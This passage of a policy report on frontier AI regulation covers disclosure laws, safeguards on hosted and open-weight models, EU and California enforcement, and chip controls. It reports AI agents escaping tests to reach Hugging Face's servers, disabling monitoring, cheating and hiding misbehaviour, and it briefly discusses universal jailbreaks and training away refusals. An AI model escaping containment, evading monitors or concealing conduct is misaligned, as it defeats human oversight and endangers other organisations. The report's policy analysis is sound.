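This argument largely doesn't apply to SB 53, because the law covers anyone who trains a large enough model, whether or not they sell it, and expressly mentions internal use.

But the quarterly summaries that large developers send the state cover their risk assessments, not what the agents did, and three months is a long time between summaries. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers about three days after their first messages on the rebuilt board. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by almost 80 percent in three months.

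The European Code asks for information that would be more useful than what California requires. In its report on a model, a company must describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months. But the report isn't due until the model reaches the market, so California officials find out about internal models sooner, even though EU officials probably get more detail about the models reported to them.

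### Proposals to regulate development itself

The Code already restricts development in principle, because its signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they find the systemic risk acceptable. But each company makes that judgement itself, and the commitment may not cover a model that the company never plans to sell.

Lagodinsky wants the law to apply earlier because he thinks the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should say which precautions they can demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, looking for the cause in how the company trained and used the model.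 The head of Google DeepMind has called for a dedicated oversight body for frontier AI, and the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*. Newsom's office has proposed oversight for California that would start with training.

Governments could also make developers pay for the damage, which would not require officials to inspect research. But the EU has shelved its plans for AI liability rules. Under its general product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that should be enough to avoid liability, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to keep the product under its control.

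Developers' most obvious objection to inspection is that it would expose trade secrets, because a regulator supervising development would see training methods and plans that are very valuable to competitors. METR's investigation suggests that this risk is manageable. Its researchers worked with unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI removed some figures from the published report and limited it to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

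OpenAI invited METR to investigate and set the period METR could examine. METR admits it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access would remove that pressure because investigators would not need an invitation.

A more serious objection is that regulation could hinder research. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and a regulator with the power to order such a halt could also stop work that makes models safer. Safety researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, so a strict rule on dangerous models would affect them first. Isolating tests can also make them less realistic. The British institute opened its tests to the internet because a real attacker would have internet access, and a test without it may underestimate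 what the model can do. The effect on research would depend on the rule. Requiring permission for each experiment would hinder it greatly, while requiring isolated test environments and live monitoring would mostly oblige companies to do what OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute have already promised to do.

Models in development also change constantly, so it's hard to say what a regulator would be approving. OpenAI began training several research models in May and June. The cheating became more common during a training run, so an inspection at the start could easily have missed it. Rules for the company and its computers would last longer than approval of a particular model. A rule could require staff to tell someone with the power to stop the tests if they find an agent on the internet without permission. At OpenAI, that rule would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the agents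 reached Hugging Face.

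## Safeguards after release and open-weight models

If a model runs on its developer's own servers, a regulator can still ask the developer to control how people use it after it goes on sale. The developer can refuse a user's request, close a customer's account or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up those controls over every downloaded copy.

### Controls on a hosted model

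Users find ways around trained refusals, so many developers add filters. These are often smaller models that check the user's messages and the main model's answers, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. But a filter has no more context for a request than the main model does. An engineer testing her own company's network asks for much the same help as someone breaking into another company's, so a filter strict enough to stop the intruder also blocks the engineer.

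Developers use account checks to establish who their customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Developers also monitor use over time, since a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does, and they ban accounts that look malicious.

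A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. This works fast (in June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government order), but it also hurts every honest customer. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the suspension raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services.

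The European Code of Practice lists trained refusals, filters and staged access among the measures signatories can choose from, and calls for safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither text sets a limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

### How well the safeguards hold

Safeguards still fail against experts. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to Computer Weekly. Protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's summary.

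This is real progress from a very low base. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break will stop a curious amateur, but not a criminal group that can pay an expert. The 40-fold figure also compares only two models, on a type of misuse that developers guard heavily, so it is weak evidence about hacking. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, hours of expert time will no longer be a good measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

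Imperfect safeguards can still be useful in combination. Suppose that refusals, filters and monitoring each independently stop 90 percent of harmful attempts. Then one attempt in 1,000 gets through. Someone who can try 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so it is important for the developer to close the account long before then. Real safeguards are less independent, because wording that gets past one may well get past the next. A regulator would therefore learn more from how long an expert took to break the whole system, and how quickly the developer noticed and fixed the flaw, than from a list of safeguards.

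### What changes when the weights are public

Filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to apply these safeguards to everyone. People can copy the model, share it and run it on private machines, where neither the developer nor a regulator can see what they do with it. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer could do little beyond taking down its own download page.

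Trained refusals remain in a model's weights after release, but users can train them away. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so that it refused less and still did most ordinary tasks. Users often don't need to remove the refusals at all. AISI said refusals had hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models.

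A more promising safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Leaving out hacking material would be harder, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software also makes a model good at programming.

A regulator has to make nearly all its demands before the developer releases a model's weights, because afterward it can only deal with the consequences. Before release, it can ask the developer to test the model with the refusals removed, as an attacker would run it, to filter the training data, and to give defenders access first.

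### How far behind open models are

The most capable models have consistently been closed, and several groups measure how long open ones take to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks this lag for both general ability and hacking, while AISI has published figures only for hacking.

| Published by | Ability | Models or period | Lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General | To October 2025 | About 3 months |
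| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability is closing, but estimates vary enough to make the trend uncertain. CAISI, the American institute, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind. That difference of two to three months is about as large as the change in AISI's range. The gap in general ability, if anything, widened slightly.

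The gap between open and closed models may widen or narrow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will fail to keep up in every area. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. That is only a suspicion, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is right, distillation from closed models is helping open models catch up, and the developers of closed models could slow this by guarding their models' outputs better.

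For now, free-to-download models seem to match the hacking abilities that companies restrict at the frontier after roughly four to seven months. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the model later beat AISI's hardest cyber range. If the lag holds, someone will publish the weights of a comparable model between January and April 2027.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). In July, AISI cautioned that the gap it had measured did not predict whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, so a downloadable rival became available a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

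How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview depends on the test. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. But Epoch AI's broader index puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the frontier. Counting back from its release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

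GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the best models of August. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, it completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, whereas the newer Mythos 5 completed 247. In Irregular's testing, it finished three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra had finished nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. This gap is little comfort to an organisation with weak defences, because its safety depends on what attackers can do, however far they are behind the best laboratory.

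Z.ai used the two weeks for security assessments, added filters and monitoring, and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. These measures protect the version on Z.ai's servers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the competing, closed Claude models. But Irregular's result is consistent with theirs, because GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

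### How the rules treat open models

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users do not qualify under the Commission's guidelines.

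The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, but efficient open models can fall below the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all released in December 2025 or January 2026, took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about half the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model as posing systemic risk, its developer keeps the exemption however well the model can hack. Even if the Commission does designate one, many of the extra duties are designed for developers that still control their models.

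Both the Biden and Trump administrations have favoured open models. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency, reporting under Biden's executive order, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. The voluntary review framework of 2026 leaves open models out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, but its threshold is even higher than the EU's.

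Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so China's rules matter more here than any other country's. Its compulsory filing for public chatbots does not stop a laboratory from publishing weights for the rest of the world. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, the country's most influential AI standards body responded to the global spread of open-source models and expressed concern about their misuse, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A third version followed in September 2026. The framework is guidance, however, and Z.ai's two-week delay appears to have been the company's own decision.

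### The dispute over openness

AISI warns about open weights but also makes some of the best arguments for them. Users can adapt an open model to their own work and run it without sending data to its developer. They also don't risk having it changed or taken away, as happened to people who relied on Fable 5 in June. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Open models are also cheap. At list prices, a long attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

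Letting a handful of companies decide who gets the strongest models has its own dangers. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its point is fair. Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners.

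Those who want limits mostly accept these benefits but object that a release can't be undone. A developer that underestimates a model can correct the mistake only if the model is closed. Misuse is also a real concern. Axios reported in June that hackers were already discussing how to exploit GLM-5.2.

Supporters of open weights and supporters of limits are often talking about different models. Nearly all the benefits of openness are available from models that are no use for serious attacks, and the case for limits concerns the few that could help with one. A rule could leave most open models alone and delay the release of weights only for models that cross a danger level in testing. Like licensing, such a rule could not stop developers abroad from publishing their weights.

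### Patching before the attackers arrive

If AI abilities spread within months whatever governments do, it may be sensible to use those months to strengthen defences. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". On this view, restricting a frontier model is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare, and it fails only if nobody uses that time.

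Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the first large trial of the idea. The company gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and over 40 more organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, benefited most visibly. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

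Few others managed anything similar. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers of open-source software had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, or 6 percent. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. AISI's tests are evidence against this, since AISI called the jump in hacking ability that April one of the largest it had seen, but Schneier is right that outsiders could not check the numbers.

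The 6 percent figure shows where the difficulty lies, though it is a little unfair as a verdict because it dates from 45 days after the announcement, less than a third of the way to GLM-5.3's release. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the Linux Foundation described them as already under more stress than ever, partly because of a flood of AI-generated bug reports. Anthropic's direct donations to open-source security came to $4 million, a small sum compared with the credits. The company itself said that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and in June it announced that it would gradually shift its support towards that work.

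A patch also has to reach users, which the programmer behind jyn.dev calls the remaining hard part. Until it does, publishing the fix can increase the risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Even Mozilla, which made the best use of its head start, was therefore exposed until its updates reached users.

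Governments can shorten that interval, for instance by requiring suppliers of critical software to ship a fix as soon as they publish it and paying maintainers to write the fixes. But software is the favourable case, because a browser update can reach most users within days. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, so a head start of four to seven months would be much less useful against a model that could help design a pathogen.

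## Investigations, penalties and regulators' capacity

Rules on testing or disclosure change little unless someone can find breaches and make them expensive. The European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies but had announced no findings against them and imposed no fines. California had sued OpenAI, but under laws not written for AI.

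### The steps from a question to a fine

European cases start informally. The European Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions between the AI Office and the developer, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate in sequence, with fines behind them:

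1. **Information request.** The Commission demands documents, such as a company's risk assessments and test results.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.
3. **Corrective measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists orders to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
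4. **Fine.** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The €15 million figure matters only for developers with turnover below €500 million. The Act's text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies the same 3 percent limit to companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for them. Using the same limit is sensible, since a company with something to hide might otherwise find it cheaper to refuse to cooperate.

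The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, the servers that run it and any level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, including an information request, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. In an emergency, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

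### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

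According to Mondaq, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data because they had not published the required summaries or joined the informal talks. A separate set of letters asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received this second set, but they included some of the most advanced developers. Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia and linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents, though most of the requests seem to have had a different purpose.

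The letters were headed "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request without penalty. Developers of general-purpose models may not have that protection, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

The Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates them to October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions about the incidents had gone out on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), so there may have been two rounds. She wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but these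 did not give the Commission an overall picture. Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answer affects the Commission's own work because incident reports can include only what the developer noticed. If monitoring gets worse, a company could report fewer incidents even as more occur.

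Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Any case will have to address the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

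The Commission has publicly used only the first of its four powers. It may not be fully equipped to use the second, because in September it was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Four months is a short time for a European investigation. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. X's first fine, of €120 million, came in December 2025, about two years after the case began. At that pace, a case opened against OpenAI now would end in late 2028.

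### California's case against OpenAI

California moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The suit's two claims rest on laws that apply to any business, not on SB 53.

The first is unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because the company was developing models it knew would cheat, hide their misbehaviour and attack other organisations. This is the state-law version of the argument that breaking a safety pledge can count as deception. According to the Associated Press, the complaint's evidence includes OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder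 to supervise.

The second claim is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could answer that a break-in at one company is a private wrong, and that Hugging Face can sue over it. The state anticipates this in its complaint by pointing to possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But a court might require evidence of harm that has already reached the public. Nuisance claims have succeeded against manufacturers in California before, though slowly. Local governments sued over lead paint in 2000 and settled for $305 million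 in 2019.

The state wants an injunction, repayment of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. It has named two OpenAI entities as defendants. If the court counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI lost control of agents in testing, the penalties would total about $400,000. The total could be higher if the court instead counted deceptive statements, which reach many people. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, because each of many thousands of communications could be a separate violation.

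The injunction may matter more than the money, because a judge could order OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests and punish it for disobeying. No Californian statute currently requires those measures in those terms. The state would first have to win its case, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

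California also has a financial interest in the industry it is suing. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but the financial interest could make legislators more cautious about penalties that might drive a company out.

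### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them.

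The order could not cancel any state law. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress can do that, through a process called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt at pre-emption has stalled.

Supporters of pre-emption reasonably object to duplication. A frontier developer sells the same model everywhere, and reporting one incident to three states by different deadlines does not improve safety. But Congress has passed no national rule to replace the state laws. If it overrode them now, American developers would be left with voluntary promises, general consumer law and whatever the executive branch chose to do with its export powers.

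Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Pre-emption on its own therefore looks unlikely in the next Congress, although Democrats might accept it in exchange for strong federal standards. Trump could veto such a deal, so the state laws will probably remain for some time. Bonta's suit is also fairly safe, because a federal act overriding state AI laws would not necessarily affect the deception and nuisance laws he relies on.

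### What the maximum penalties amount to

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe it is. New York's RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For comparison, Christoph calculates that 3 percent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies turnover above €300 billion, or roughly $355 billion. At that rate, Alphabet would need these lengths of time to take in each maximum:

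| Law | Maximum penalty | Time for Alphabet to take it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover | 11 days |
| New York RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | About four and a half minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About a minute and a half |
| California unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation and defendant | About a quarter of a second |

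Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising, so the American penalties would be larger relative to the revenue of a company that sells only AI, but they would still be small. A developer that earned $10 million a day from a new model would earn SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation in less than two and a half hours. If obeying its safety framework meant delaying the model by a week, the penalty alone would give it little reason to wait. Bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit might cost it far more.

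The maximum European fine, 3 percent of annual turnover, is large enough to concern a company's board, but the company also considers how likely it is to pay. With a one in ten chance of the full fine, the expected cost is 0.3 percent of annual turnover, or about one day's revenue. The maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, so if a developer's sales triple in a year, it falls to 1 percent of current sales.

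A ban could cost much more than a fine. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine, and a withdrawal order could last longer than that.

### The people who enforce the rules

In a parliamentary reply, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (The Next Web, 2026) put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36. On either count, a few dozen people supervise the most advanced models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese competitors, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands.

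The European Commission is adding staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new team of 38, but it will probably help less than its size suggests. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reports about 40 advertised contract posts, split between the frontier unit and another that handles general compliance. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

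Low pay makes these posts hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found jobs advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000, with light taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Commission also hires only EU citizens, and its hiring process takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

Senior posts have stayed empty for long periods. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 19 months later in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

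Britain's institute shows that a government can hire faster. It had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and it started with £100 million, compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It has a larger expert staff than the EU but, unlike the EU, can't fine anyone or demand access to a model.

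Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, less than a tenth of what the British institute started with, and the American institute also depends on companies' consent. California passed SB 53 without creating a specialist regulator, so the state's emergency office and attorney general handle the law on top of their many other duties. KPBS reports that the attorney general's office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. Because the state can't inspect the models itself, it has few other ways to get the information.

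The volume of evidence is itself a problem. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for its July disclosure. At an hour per run, reviewing them all would take 40 officials about two years. Regulators will have to use AI to read the transcripts, as METR did, and then check the AI's work.

Outside help can make up for some of the shortage. The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, where a single tip could save months of searching. But many of the best outside evaluators already work with the companies. The independence rules require the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, so it may have to choose between the most expert evaluators and the more independent ones.

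### Years for a law, weeks for a model

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about eleven weeks later. At that rate, a company would launch about 25 models in the time it took the Commission to go from proposing the Act to gaining those enforcement powers.

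The comparison is partly unfair, because a law should outlast the products it covers. The AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risk apply equally to the models of 2023 and 2026. Slow enforcement is a bigger problem. If the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold during a two-year case.

Delay weakens an order to withdraw a model more than it weakens a fine. Once the model is obsolete, withdrawing it would achieve almost nothing, but a fine for past conduct can still deter other companies. The interim measures are therefore the most important part of the European procedure for a dangerous new model, and the Commission has not yet used them.

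China has fined AI companies while officials in Brussels are still reading replies, but the Chinese fines were for firms selling a different kind of product, AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. An official can judge such a service largely by using it and reading what it tells customers. Showing that a developer underestimated the risk of an agent escaping from a test requires internal records and people who can interpret them. The Chinese fines are therefore poor evidence of how quickly any government could prove that kind of case.

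### Whether the threat is enough

The Commission's defenders can argue that fines are a bad measure of success, because a company that fixes a problem after a letter from the Commission never appears in a list of penalties. Christoph says that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. Most leading Western AI developers signed the Code of Practice a year before anyone could fine them for breaking the AI Act.

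Access to models gives this argument some support. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesman then said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The approaching deadline may have helped, but the company was also under heavy public pressure. By then the British institute had tested Mythos without any legal power, which suggests that a tester's expertise matters to companies as well as its authority.

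The August requests are evidence on the other side. A year after the duty to publish a training-data summary began, more than 30 companies had neither published one nor joined the informal talks. Some may have had only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. The rest apparently put off complying because the rule carried no penalties.

Threatening to withdraw a model from the market also works only if companies believe the Commission would do it. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Withdrawing a leading American model would provoke a stronger reaction and take the product away from European businesses that had built on it. Developers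 know this, so they may think the Commission is least likely to use its most powerful measure.

Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission could make its threat more credible, without withdrawing any models, by demanding full access to one frontier model, testing it and publishing the results. This would show developers that it can check their claims.

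## Chip controls and international agreements

A government can regulate the companies on its territory and the products on its market, but downloaded weights cross borders easily, and so do agents, as the Medicare breach showed. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can also rent computers in another.

Chips are much easier to control because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few firms can make the best ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. Governments that can influence these five firms can largely decide who gets new AI chips. The United States has used this leverage since 2022 to slow China down. Advocates of an international agreement want to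 use it to check that nobody, including the United States, trains models above an agreed limit.

### American export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China products that fell just below the limits. A year later the government tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, but it did not replace it for another 18 months.

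In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls on China by clearing the sale of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not its best, under a plan that gave the US government a 25 percent fee. Under a January 2026 rule, officials then began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that exporters had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and that officials had approved more than 879,000. Of those, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

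Few of these chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to a lack of Chinese orders, as China tries to build its own chip industry.

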